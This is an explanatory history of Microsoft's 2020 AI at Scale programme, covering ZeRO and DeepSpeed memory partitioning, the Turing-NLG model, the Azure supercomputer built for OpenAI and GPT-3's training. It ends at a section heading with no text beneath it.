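# Microsoft's AI at Scale: the Turing models, DeepSpeed and the 2020 OpenAI supercomputer

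## Before 2020: why larger language models needed new machines and software

AI at Scale was a company-wide programme for building very large AI models, which Microsoft presented at its Build developers' conference in May 2020. It combined Microsoft's Turing family of language models, the DeepSpeed software library for training models of that size, and the computing clusters of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft aimed to open all three to outside developers. At the same conference, it announced a supercomputer that it had built in Azure solely for OpenAI, a research company.

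Researchers had good reason to want larger language models, but the largest ones no longer fitted on a single processor. This problem had become acute during 2019 and motivated Microsoft's AI at Scale programme.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, write the probability of a text as a product of such estimates, one per token:

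p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A program that can compute these factors can also generate text: it picks a likely token, appends it and repeats.

To make an estimate, the model turns the text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of other numbers. The entries in those tables are the model's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

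In each training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model's layers (the forward pass) and predicts the next token at every position. It compares each prediction with the actual next token, then works back through the layers (the backward pass) to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. A routine called the optimizer then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Adam, a popular optimizer, bases each move on two running averages that it stores for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Because the text supplies the right answers, nobody has to label anything, and the training set is limited only by the text available on the web.

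In *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), a team at the chip maker NVIDIA ran 300,000 training steps with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about half a million tokens per step.

### Why researchers wanted more parameters

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and NVIDIA trained three models of similar design. Both teams tested their models on LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. A person could guess that word only after reading much of the text before it.

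| Trained by | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 117 million | 46.0% |
| OpenAI | 345 million | 55.5% |
| OpenAI | 762 million | 60.1% |
| OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 63.2% |
| NVIDIA | 355 million | 45.2% |
| NVIDIA | 2.5 billion | 61.7% |
| NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 66.5% |

Within each series, the training text stayed the same and accuracy rose with size. Data and procedure plainly mattered too, since NVIDIA's 2.5-billion-parameter model scored below OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Further gains also took increasingly large numbers of added parameters. NVIDIA's last step more than tripled the parameter count and raised accuracy by about five points. Still, nothing suggested a limit to these gains. Radford and colleagues reported that even their largest model underfit its 40 gigabytes of web text, meaning that it had not yet learned all the regularities in the text.

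BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words from the text on both sides, was an exception to the benefits of size. It had got worse when earlier researchers enlarged it beyond 336 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues traced the problem to the order of two operations inside each layer. After they rearranged these, BERT-style models kept improving with size up to 3.9 billion parameters.

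Google trained the largest language model that year, T5, which had up to 11 billion parameters. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) described the model and treated it as common knowledge that a larger model trained on a larger data set would often do better. They also noted that such models might not fit on a single machine. Google could spread them across its "pods" of 1,024 custom chips connected by fast links, but most other laboratories relied on NVIDIA's graphics processing units, or GPUs.

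### Where the memory went

The standard GPU for this work, NVIDIA's V100, had at most 32 gigabytes (GB) of memory. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 GB at two bytes each, and yet the model could not train on such a card with the usual software. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper from the Microsoft team behind DeepSpeed, explain why by counting the bytes that training needs for every parameter:

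- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, in a compact 16-bit format that the GPU processes quickly;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 12 bytes for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and Adam's two running averages, at 4 bytes apiece.

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 24 GB for GPT-2. Training must also store activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. For GPT-2, processing 32 sequences at a time, these would take up about 60 GB. Engineers can cut that to about 8 GB by discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed, which increases computation by roughly a third. Even then, the total is 32 GB, plus the working space the software needs.

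In Rajbhandari and colleagues' tests, the largest model that fit in GPU memory had 1.4 billion parameters. Their log of a run at almost exactly that size shows that each GPU had room for only one sequence at a time. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, already exceeded this limit. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, an 8.3-billion-parameter model needs 133 GB of memory before it processes any text.

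### Three ways to divide the work

Buying more GPUs did not by itself make room for larger models, because data parallelism, the simplest way to use many GPUs, does not reduce the memory needed on each one. Suppose four GPUs share a batch of 512 sequences. Each holds a complete copy of the model, processes 128 sequences and computes its own gradients. The GPUs then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the four copies stay identical. The GPUs spend little time idle as long as the averaging is quick. But every GPU still needs the full 16 bytes per parameter, so a thousand GPUs run out of memory at the same model size as one. Adding copies also tends to enlarge the batch, and beyond a certain size, larger batches make learning less efficient.

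The averaging uses an operation called all-reduce, in which every GPU contributes a list of numbers and ends up with the combined list. For example, if GPU A has the gradients (2, 6) and GPU B has (4, 10), B sends its 4 to A, which computes the average, 3, and A sends its 6 to B, which computes 8. They then exchange results, so both hold (3, 8). Software for large clusters follows the same two stages, each of which moves about as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model of GPT-2's size, this is about 6 GB of traffic per GPU at every step, and the next step cannot begin until the exchange finishes.

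Tensor parallelism attacks the memory problem by cutting up the layers themselves. In NVIDIA's version, part of each layer multiplies its input X by a table A, applies a simple curve called GeLU to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second table B. With two GPUs, one takes the left half of A's columns and the other takes the right half:

Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂)

The two GPUs have not had to exchange data so far, because GeLU acts on each number separately. If the engineers had cut A by rows, each GPU would hold only part of every sum, and the two would have to add their parts before applying GeLU. The engineers cut B by rows, so one GPU computes Y₁B₁ and the other computes Y₂B₂, and one all-reduce adds the two products into the layer's output.

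Each GPU now stores half of the layer's parameters, gradients and optimizer data. It still needs the whole input X, so not all activation memory is halved. Communication is the bigger drawback. Each full layer requires two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The 8.3-billion-parameter model had 72 layers, so it needed 288 all-reduces per forward and backward pass, not counting the extra ones for recomputing activations. The GPUs are mostly idle during each exchange. Shoeybi and colleagues nevertheless kept 77 per cent of the ideal speed with each model split across eight GPUs. They then combined the two methods, running 64 of these eight-GPU copies in parallel on 512 GPUs.

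Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and assigns groups of layers to different GPUs. If a model has 40 layers and there are four GPUs, the first holds layers 1 to 10, the second holds 11 to 20, and so on, and each passes its output to the next. Each GPU needs only a quarter of the memory for parameters, and communication is light because data crosses between GPUs only at the three boundaries. But if a batch goes through in one piece, only one GPU is busy at a time, so engineers split it into micro-batches. With eight micro-batches, the forward pass takes eleven time slots and each GPU is idle for three of them, or about 27 per cent of the time. With 32, the idle share drops below 9 per cent. Reducing these idle periods, known as "bubbles", takes larger batches, which may slow learning and need more memory for activations. Some designs avoid bubbles by letting GPUs work with slightly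 outdated parameters, but they have to store several versions of the parameters, and the training is no longer quite the same.

The speed of the connections between GPUs limited how far these methods could scale. Inside one of NVIDIA's DGX-2 servers, 16 GPUs exchanged data over short connections through dedicated switching chips, at 300 GB per second. Traffic to another server went through a network adapter and a cable, a link that Rajbhandari and colleagues put at 12.5 GB per second. Each server had eight adapters, so its 16 GPUs shared 100 GB per second. The 6 GB exchange from the GPT-2 example would take a fiftieth of a second within the server and about half a second over a single network link. The slower link is adequate for data parallelism, which communicates once per step, but too slow for tensor parallelism, which stops to communicate several times in every layer.

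When Microsoft used Megatron-LM to spread a 40-billion-parameter model across two DGX-2 servers, each GPU managed about five trillion operations per second, according to the company's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*. That was under 5 per cent of the hardware's theoretical peak, whereas NVIDIA's own single-GPU baseline had reached 30 per cent. Microsoft was promoting a rival method when it published the figure, but NVIDIA's engineers placed the limit at much the same point, a single server. They expected models above 16 billion parameters to outgrow one server, and recommended combining tensor and pipeline parallelism for those models.

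### How Microsoft came to the problem

Microsoft had a commercial interest in language software long before 2020. Looking back in 2023, it cited the spell checker in Word, automatic photo captions in PowerPoint and a translator covering more than 100 languages. By spring 2020 it was also using a Turing model to answer questions in its search engine, Bing, and to suggest email replies in Outlook.

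Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI had been less steady. GeekWire reconstructed them in January 2026 from court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies, which Musk's side had selected to support his case. In 2016 OpenAI moved its research to Azure, after its co-founder Sam Altman negotiated $50 million worth of computing over three years. The following summer it asked Microsoft for 10,000 GPU servers to train a system for the video game Dota 2. The Microsoft executive Jason Zander judged the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

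Eighteen months later Scott was arguing for a large investment. He gave his reasons in an email of 12 June 2019 to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the co-founder Bill Gates, which became public through the US antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) described it in *Fortune* as four pages long, and much of it remains redacted. In the legible part of the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admits that he had dismissed the game-playing contests between AI laboratories as stunts, and that he changed his mind when Google used the same infrastructure for language. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce the large version of BERT "because our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". Google, meanwhile, was putting BERT into its products, and Google Search's score on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked had risen by ten percentage points. Scott put Microsoft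 "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale". Nadella replied the same day, copying in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and said the email explained why he wanted the deal.

Microsoft lacked the clusters, networks and software to train even a modest model like BERT-large quickly. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, which take up less than 6 GB at 16 bytes each. That fits easily on one V100, so GPU memory can hardly have been the obstacle.

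More of the reasoning came out at the trial of Musk's suit in May 2026. GeekWire reported on a confidential June 2019 memo in which Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and needed a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show the company what to build. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates would have preferred to do the work in-house. Scott and Hood had every reason to make the gap with Google look wide, since they were asking for $1 billion. The six months lost on BERT are harder to dismiss, because Scott gave that detail in private and it is specific and unflattering to his own company.

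Microsoft and OpenAI announced their deal on 22 July 2019. According to Microsoft (2019), the companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology in Azure, OpenAI would move its services there, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the results. OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider. It said its research required "a lot of capital for computational power", and that it would rather license technology than become a product company to raise the money.

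The $1 billion went to OpenAI's new for-profit arm (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft's stake was "significant but not majority", and the magazine noted that part of the cash might return to Microsoft as payment for Azure. Before the signing, Hood had expected that if the venture succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed Microsoft's return on the investment, which OpenAI's new structure capped.

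The announcement described the planned machine as a platform "of unprecedented scale" but gave no processor count or date. Microsoft supplied the figures ten months later, at Build.

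## February to May 2020: ZeRO, DeepSpeed and Turing-NLG

Microsoft released the software behind AI at Scale three months before it presented the programme. DeepSpeed, a free library for training large models in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI systems, came out on 10 February 2020. The same day, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter language model it had trained with DeepSpeed. The core of the library was a memory-saving method called ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer). Under ZeRO, each GPU still processes its own share of the batch, as in ordinary data parallelism, but the GPUs divide up data that each would otherwise store in full.

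### What the copies cost

The optimizer accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes that training needs per parameter, because it works in 32-bit numbers. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 would leave it at 1, and even a long series of small updates could have no effect. The optimizer therefore applies each update to a 32-bit copy of the parameter, then rounds the result to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

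A model with P parameters needs 2P + 2P + 12P = 16P bytes for its parameters, gradients and optimizer data, which engineers call the model states. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, that is 120 GB. In ordinary data parallelism on 64 GPUs, every GPU would have to hold a full copy, so together they would use 7.7 terabytes of memory to store 120 GB of distinct data. Most of this data is also unused most of the time. As Rajbhandari and colleagues point out, a GPU needs a layer's parameters only while it is computing that layer. It needs the optimizer's data only at the end of the step.

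### The three stages of ZeRO

ZeRO removes the duplicates in three stages, each of which includes the one before.

Stage 1 splits the optimizer's data across N GPUs. Each GPU stores the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter for only 1/N of the parameters. At the end of each step, it updates those parameters and sends the new values to all the other GPUs.

Stage 2 also splits the gradients. A GPU that updates only 1/N of the parameters needs the averaged gradients only for those parameters. As the backward pass moves through the layers, the software sends each group of gradients to the GPU that needs them, and the other GPUs immediately free the memory.

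Stage 3 splits the parameters too, so no GPU stores the whole model. When the forward pass reaches a group of layers, the GPU that stores their parameters broadcasts them. The other GPUs use the parameters and then discard them. The backward pass repeats this in reverse order. Every GPU still computes whole layers, rather than a piece of each as in tensor parallelism, so developers don't have to rewrite the model.

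| Method | Bytes per GPU | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 1 trillion parameters, 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16P | 120 GB | 16 TB |
| Stage 1 | 4P + 12P/N | 31.4 GB | 4.0 TB |
| Stage 2 | 2P + 14P/N | 16.6 GB | 2.0 TB |
| Stage 3 | 16P/N | 1.9 GB | 15.6 GB |

With stages 1 and 2, adding GPUs helps only up to a point, because each GPU still stores 4 bytes per model parameter in stage 1 and 2 bytes in stage 2. On 32 GB cards, that rules out models above 8 billion parameters in stage 1 and 16 billion in stage 2, before counting activations. Stage 3 has no such limit, so the model states of any model would fit with enough GPUs.

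### Why the first two stages add no traffic

In ordinary data parallelism, the GPUs average their gradients in two rounds. In the earlier two-GPU example, after the first round, GPU A has the average gradient for the first parameter, 3, and GPU B has the average for the second, 8. In the second round, they swap these averages, and then both GPUs update both parameters.

Under stages 1 and 2, the GPUs update the parameters between the two rounds. A uses the 3 to update the first parameter, B uses the 8 to update the second, and they swap the new parameters instead of the averages. Each round still moves about P numbers per GPU, so the total remains 2P.

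Stage 3 adds a third round of communication, raising the volume from 2P to 3P. The GPUs must circulate the parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and they must still average the gradients. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per number, traffic rises from 30 GB to 45 GB per GPU at every step. The slowdown depends on the network and on how much of the transfer can overlap with computation. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated only the volume, since they had not yet built stage 3.

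### Google's earlier version

Google had already split the optimizer's work in 2019, mainly to save time. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) described the company's entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed. When Google trained a translation model on 2,048 cores of its custom chips, each core processed only one training example per step. The forward and backward passes were quick, but every core repeated the same Adam update for the entire model, which took about 45 per cent of the step time. The engineers instead had each core update part of the model and send the result to the other cores.

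*Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presented the full method that April. They placed the update between the two rounds of the gradient exchange, as ZeRO does, and cut the translation model's step from 46.5 to 25.6 milliseconds. They also kept Adam's running averages split across devices between steps and gave a formula for the memory this saved. This was essentially ZeRO's first stage. In reviewing the field in 2021, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM engineers credited Google with introducing the idea and described ZeRO as extending it to gradients and parameters. The May 2020 version of the ZeRO paper cites neither Google paper.

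Microsoft's contribution was to use the split to fit larger models, extend it to the rest of the model states, and put the first two stages into a library that PyTorch users could download.

### Activations and wasted space

Once the model states are small, activations can become the next limit on memory. Tensor parallelism makes this worse, because every GPU that shares a layer keeps the layer's whole input. For a 100-billion-parameter model split across 16 GPUs and trained on 32 sequences at a time, the saved inputs alone take about 33 GB per GPU. DeepSpeed has each GPU keep a sixteenth of them, or about 2 GB, and reassembles them when the backward pass needs them. This adds less than 10 per cent to the traffic between GPUs that tensor parallelism already creates. If memory is still short, DeepSpeed can move these pieces to the server's main memory. It also reserves unbroken blocks of GPU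 memory in advance, because Microsoft's engineers had seen runs fail with over 30 per cent of the memory free but scattered in fragments too small to use.

### What Microsoft released and what it tested

The February version of DeepSpeed contained only stage 1. Microsoft added stage 2 and the activation savings in May, at Build. According to Microsoft's *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed*, ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters, while stage 1 could handle 6 billion and stage 2 could handle 13 billion. With stage 2, researchers could therefore train a model larger than Google's T5, which had 11 billion parameters, without splitting the model's layers. On 128 GPUs, though, a 13-billion-parameter model left room for only two sequences per GPU.

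For still larger models, Microsoft combined ZeRO with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism and tested the combination on 400 V100s in 25 DGX-2 servers. A model with 100 billion parameters ran at over 38 teraFLOP/s per GPU, about 30 per cent of the hardware's peak, for a total of over 15 petaFLOP/s. The largest model tested had 170 billion parameters. These were speed tests, and Microsoft did not train a model of either size to completion.

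Microsoft advertised stage 2 as up to ten times faster than the state of the art. The comparison was with Megatron-LM alone, stretched across many servers. The setups for the 100-billion-parameter model were very different:

| | Megatron-LM alone | Megatron-LM with ZeRO |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the test | 384 | 400 |
| GPUs per copy of the model | 128 (eight servers) | 16 (one server) |
| Copies | 3 | 25 |
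| Sequences per copy | 2 | 32 |
| Sequences per step | 6 | 800 |

ZeRO let each copy of the model fit inside one server, so only the gradients and updated parameters had to cross the slow links between servers. Without it, the GPUs had to stop several times in every layer to exchange data over those links. The tenfold speedup was real, but it shows how badly tensor parallelism worked across servers. Microsoft did not test the combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism that NVIDIA's engineers had recommended for models of this size, so the figure is little evidence of how ZeRO would have compared with a well-designed mixture of methods.

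Microsoft also reported "superlinear" scaling, meaning that total speed more than doubled when it doubled the number of GPUs training a 60-billion-parameter model. This is possible because ZeRO stores a smaller share of the model states on each GPU as the cluster grows. The freed memory can hold more sequences, and GPUs work more efficiently on larger batches. The engineers raised the batch from 64 sequences on 64 GPUs to 1,600 on 400 GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues expected batches of this size not to harm learning, but the superlinear scaling could not continue indefinitely, since overly large batches slow learning.

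The May release also sped up training for smaller models, through changes that had little to do with ZeRO. Microsoft rewrote the GPU routines for the model's layers to merge several operations and move less data to and from memory. It then trained BERT-large in 44 minutes on 1,024 V100s, compared with NVIDIA's 67 minutes on the same number. A year earlier, Scott had complained that Microsoft took about six months to reproduce that model. His figure covered the whole effort, not a single training run, but the company had clearly caught up on models of this size.

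In May 2020, Stage 3 and the trillion-parameter model in the ZeRO paper's title still existed only as analysis. The model would fit in memory, since 16 terabytes of model states divided among 1,024 GPUs comes to 15.6 GB each, but training it would require too much computing power. Rajbhandari and colleagues started from NVIDIA's 67-minute BERT run and assumed that a trillion-parameter model would need 3,000 times as much computation per example. Even with no more training text than BERT, training would take 140 days on 1,024 GPUs. With a realistic amount of text, they expected it to take over a year.

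### Turing-NLG

Turing-NLG (Turing Natural Language Generation), built by Microsoft's applied research group Project Turing, was the only large model that Microsoft had fully trained with ZeRO by then. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020), the model has 78 layers and represents each token as 4,256 numbers between layers. Each layer has 28 attention heads, which work in parallel to draw information from earlier tokens.

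Microsoft trained the model on 256 V100s, which NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model* describes as 16 DGX-2 servers with 16 GPUs each. Training took 300,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 157 billion tokens. Microsoft did not say how long this took, but the time can be roughly estimated from the number of operations. Training with recomputed activations takes about eight operations per parameter per token: two in the forward pass, two to repeat it and four in the backward pass. At 41.4 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the speed that Rajbhandari and colleagues give for this model, the run would have lasted about three weeks.

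**How ZeRO changed the split.** ZeRO let Microsoft split each copy of the model across 4 GPUs instead of 16. The following calculation shows why:

- The full model states take 17 billion × 16 bytes = 272 GB.
- Without ZeRO, a 4-way split needs 272 / 4 = 68 GB per GPU, far more than a V100 has. An 8-way split needs 34 GB, still just over the limit of 32 GB. A 16-way split needs 17 GB and fits.
- With a 4-way split, 256 GPUs hold 64 copies of the model, and each GPU is responsible for 4.25 billion parameters. Stage 1 divides the optimizer's data among the 64 copies, so each GPU needs 4 × 4.25 + 12 × 4.25 / 64 = 17.8 GB.

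With stage 1, a quarter of the model thus took up nearly as little memory as a sixteenth did without ZeRO. Each server could hold four copies of the model instead of one, and the GPUs spent less time exchanging pieces of layers. Microsoft said this tripled throughput. It also said Megatron-LM alone would have needed 1,024 GPUs for a batch of 512 sequences, although engineers can also run a batch in several rounds on fewer GPUs. Megatron-LM could not have split this exact model across 16 GPUs, because it gives each GPU a whole number of attention heads and the model's 28 heads do not divide evenly by 16. The threefold gain must therefore come from an estimate or a slightly different model.

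Microsoft's accounts differ on which version of ZeRO it used to train Turing-NLG. The February post names stage 1, but the May ZeRO paper credits software that includes stage 2. The February account is more convincing because Microsoft still listed stage 2 among its future plans at the time.

**Language tests.** Microsoft followed the training schedule of NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model and used the same type of text, so a comparison of the two comes close to isolating the effect of size. One of the tests was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It measures perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

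exp(−(1/n) × [ln p(s₁) + ln p(s₂ | s₁) + … + ln p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)])

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. According to *Bigger is Better*, a research summary from DeepLearning.AI, Turing-NLG lowered the best published perplexity from 10.81 to 10.21. It also raised the record accuracy on LAMBADA from 66.51 to 67.98 per cent, a gain of only about 1.5 percentage points from doubling the number of parameters.

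Microsoft also noted that OpenAI had improved its LAMBADA scores by filtering very common words out of the model's predictions, which neither NVIDIA nor Microsoft had done. The filtering may partly explain why OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model outscored NVIDIA's 2.5-billion-parameter model.

Microsoft was more interested in practical uses. Search engines usually answered a question by highlighting a phrase in a web page, but Project Turing wanted the model to reply in a full sentence. When given a passage about the singer Jason Mraz and asked who he had been engaged to, Turing-NLG answered, "Jason Mraz was engaged to Tristan Prettyman." The team had at most 100,000 examples of such questions, passages and answers to train on. After a few thousand, the model outperformed Microsoft's previous system, which used an older type of network and had gone through the same data several times. Needing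 fewer examples was useful because Microsoft paid people to write them, but the older system was a weak baseline. Turing-NLG could also answer some questions without a passage, using what it had learned in training, and Microsoft illustrated this with a few examples.

For summarization, the team trained the model further on about four million examples from nearly all the public data sets. It compared the results with those of PEGASUS, a recent Google model, using ROUGE, a score that counts the words and word pairs a summary shares with one written by a person. Microsoft called ROUGE flawed because a good summary can use different words, so it also published samples. The sample about Microsoft's climate pledge is fluent but repeats the announcement of a climate fund.

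Microsoft offered a private demonstration of Turing-NLG to a small group of academics, so few outsiders could check its claims about the model. VentureBeat compared this to OpenAI's initial handling of GPT-2. Bing and Outlook used a different Turing model, built for understanding text.

In May, Microsoft nevertheless called Turing-NLG the world's largest "publicly available" language model in its feature article for Build. Its engineers had more accurately called it the largest "publicly known" model in both DeepSpeed announcements. Microsoft also promised in the Build article that it would "soon begin open sourcing" the Turing models, so developers evidently could not download them yet.

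## May 2020: the OpenAI supercomputer and GPT-3

At Build on 19 May 2020, Kevin Scott described AI at Scale as a way to turn large AI models into a platform. He compared them to personal computers, whose makers do not decide in advance everything buyers will do with them. Microsoft would train a general model once, at great expense, and other developers would adapt it to their own tasks with far less data and computing power. The same day, Microsoft announced the OpenAI supercomputer. Only OpenAI could use it, but Microsoft called it a first step towards offering such models and machines to everyone else. On 28 May, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model it had trained on Microsoft's hardware. GPT-3 was ten times the size of Turing-NLG.

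### What Microsoft offered developers

Microsoft had already tried the train-once approach on its own products. Its Turing model for understanding text answered questions in Bing, suggested replies in Outlook and picked out the key sentences of Word documents. In Dynamics 365, Microsoft's sales software, the model suggested what a seller should do next with a customer. Microsoft credited it with improving Bing's answers by "up to 125 percent" in some markets, but the figure means little because the company didn't name the markets or say how it measured the improvement.

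Outside developers could use two of the programme's three parts straight away. DeepSpeed was free to download, and Microsoft rented out smaller Azure clusters with the same kinds of processors and networks as OpenAI's machine. Microsoft also added training features, including some of DeepSpeed's optimizations, to ONNX Runtime, its open-source software for running trained models on different hardware. It promised an open-source release of the Turing models, including recipes for training them in Azure, but gave no date.

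### What was in the machine

Microsoft described the supercomputer as a single system and gave three figures:

- more than 285,000 CPU cores;
- 10,000 GPUs;
- 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth for each GPU server.

In May 2020, Microsoft did not disclose the supercomputer's GPU type, number of servers, location, cost or measured speed. The GPUs were almost certainly V100s. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, that they trained on V100s in a Microsoft cluster. At Build in 2024, Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said the machine had 10,000 V100s.

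The network was fast but not exceptional. Each server had 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth, or 50 GB per second. If a server held eight GPUs, a common arrangement, each GPU would have had 6.25 GB per second, the same share as in the DGX-2 servers Microsoft used for its own DeepSpeed tests. The machine stood out for its size, since Microsoft had trained Turing-NLG on only 256 GPUs. In 2023, Microsoft said it had been building similar but much smaller systems for its own teams.

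The number of CPU cores is harder to explain. With eight GPUs per server, the machine would have 1,250 GPU servers, and splitting the cores evenly among them would give each server 228, which is far too many. HPC5, an Italian supercomputer with V100s that opened the same year, used 24-core Intel processors. Two of those in each of OpenAI's GPU servers would account for 60,000 cores and leave about 225,000, presumably in servers without GPUs.

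OpenAI's accounts of its clusters support this inference. *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes an earlier Azure cluster that mixed two types of virtual machine, one with GPUs and one without. *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes a cluster that had 7,500 servers, or nodes, by January 2021 and mentions "CPU-only and GPU hosts". With eight GPUs each, 7,500 servers would hold 60,000 GPUs, six times the number Microsoft had announced. OpenAI does not say whether this cluster was part of the supercomputer.

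The most likely use for so many CPUs is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often in a game. CPUs run many copies of the game while GPUs train the model that plays it. OpenAI had trained its Dota 2 system this way, and had asked Microsoft for servers for that project in 2017. Microsoft did not explain the core count, so this is a guess.

### The "top five" claim

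Microsoft said the machine would rank among the five fastest on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their measured speed in solving a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Microsoft never submitted a result, and in 2024 Russinovich was still talking about where the machine would have ranked "if we'd submitted it". The V100's specification allows a rough check of the claim.

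NVIDIA (2019) lists a 64-bit peak of 7.8 teraFLOP/s for the V100 version with fast links between GPUs, and 7 or 8.2 for two others. Ten thousand of the 7.8-teraFLOP/s cards have a combined peak of 78 petaFLOP/s. Real machines fall short of their peak. Among the V100 systems in the top ten of TOP500's *November 2019* (2019), Japan's ABCI reached 61 per cent and America's Sierra 75 per cent. At those rates, OpenAI's GPUs would have scored between 48 and 59 petaFLOP/s.

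The following table shows the scores that they would have had to beat, with the later figures from TOP500's *June 2020* (2020).

| Rank | November 2019 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93.0 petaFLOP/s | Sierra, 94.6 petaFLOP/s |
| 4 | Tianhe-2A, 61.4 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93.0 |
| 5 | Frontera, 23.5 | Tianhe-2A, 61.4 |
| 6 | Piz Daint, 21.2 | HPC5, 35.5 |

The machine would easily have taken fifth place on the November list, which was current when Microsoft made its announcement, because it needed only about 30 per cent of its GPUs' peak performance to pass Frontera. The next list, published on 22 June, had a new leader, Japan's Fugaku, which pushed every other machine down a place. The GPUs alone would probably have come sixth on that list.

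The CPUs might have kept the machine in fifth place. If they were as fast per core as Frontera's, they would have raised its peak by about 25 petaFLOP/s, to 103, and it could have passed Tianhe-2A by achieving 60 per cent of that peak. Microsoft's claim was therefore sound when the company made it, but may have stopped being true within five weeks.

The ranking is a poor guide to performance in training language models, which mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them have a peak of 1.25 exaFLOP/s (1.25 × 10^18 operations per second). Two government machines had more V100s: Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had about 26,000, and Sierra had about 17,000. However, OpenAI had the Azure system to itself.

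### Training GPT-3

OpenAI trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to see how performance changed with size. It trained each on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3, the largest, has 96 layers and represents each token as 12,288 numbers, nearly three times as many as Turing-NLG. Its training took roughly 94,000 steps at 3.2 million tokens per step.

About 60 per cent of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues cut the archive from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 GB by keeping pages that resembled higher-quality text and removing near-duplicates. They added books, Wikipedia and pages that people had linked to, and gave most of these sources more weight than their size alone would have given them. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

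The amount of computation follows from the size of the model and the text. Leaving out any recomputation of activations, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP (OpenAI's own count is 3.14 × 10^23).
- Turing-NLG: 6 × 17 billion × 157 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

GPT-3 thus took about 20 times as much computation as Turing-NLG, from ten times the parameters and nearly twice the text.

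Memory was a problem too. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 88 V100s before storing any activations. Brown and colleagues divided the model both within each matrix multiplication and across its layers, which amounts to the mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism that NVIDIA's engineers had recommended. They chose the model's dimensions partly so that it would divide evenly among the GPUs, and split it in a way that limited traffic between servers.

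The GPT-3 paper doesn't mention DeepSpeed or ZeRO, and nothing in its description of the training suggests that OpenAI used Microsoft's software. OpenAI may still have divided up the optimizer's data with its own method. GPT-3, the best-known model from the partnership, is therefore evidence for the value of Microsoft's hardware but not of DeepSpeed.

### How many GPUs, and when

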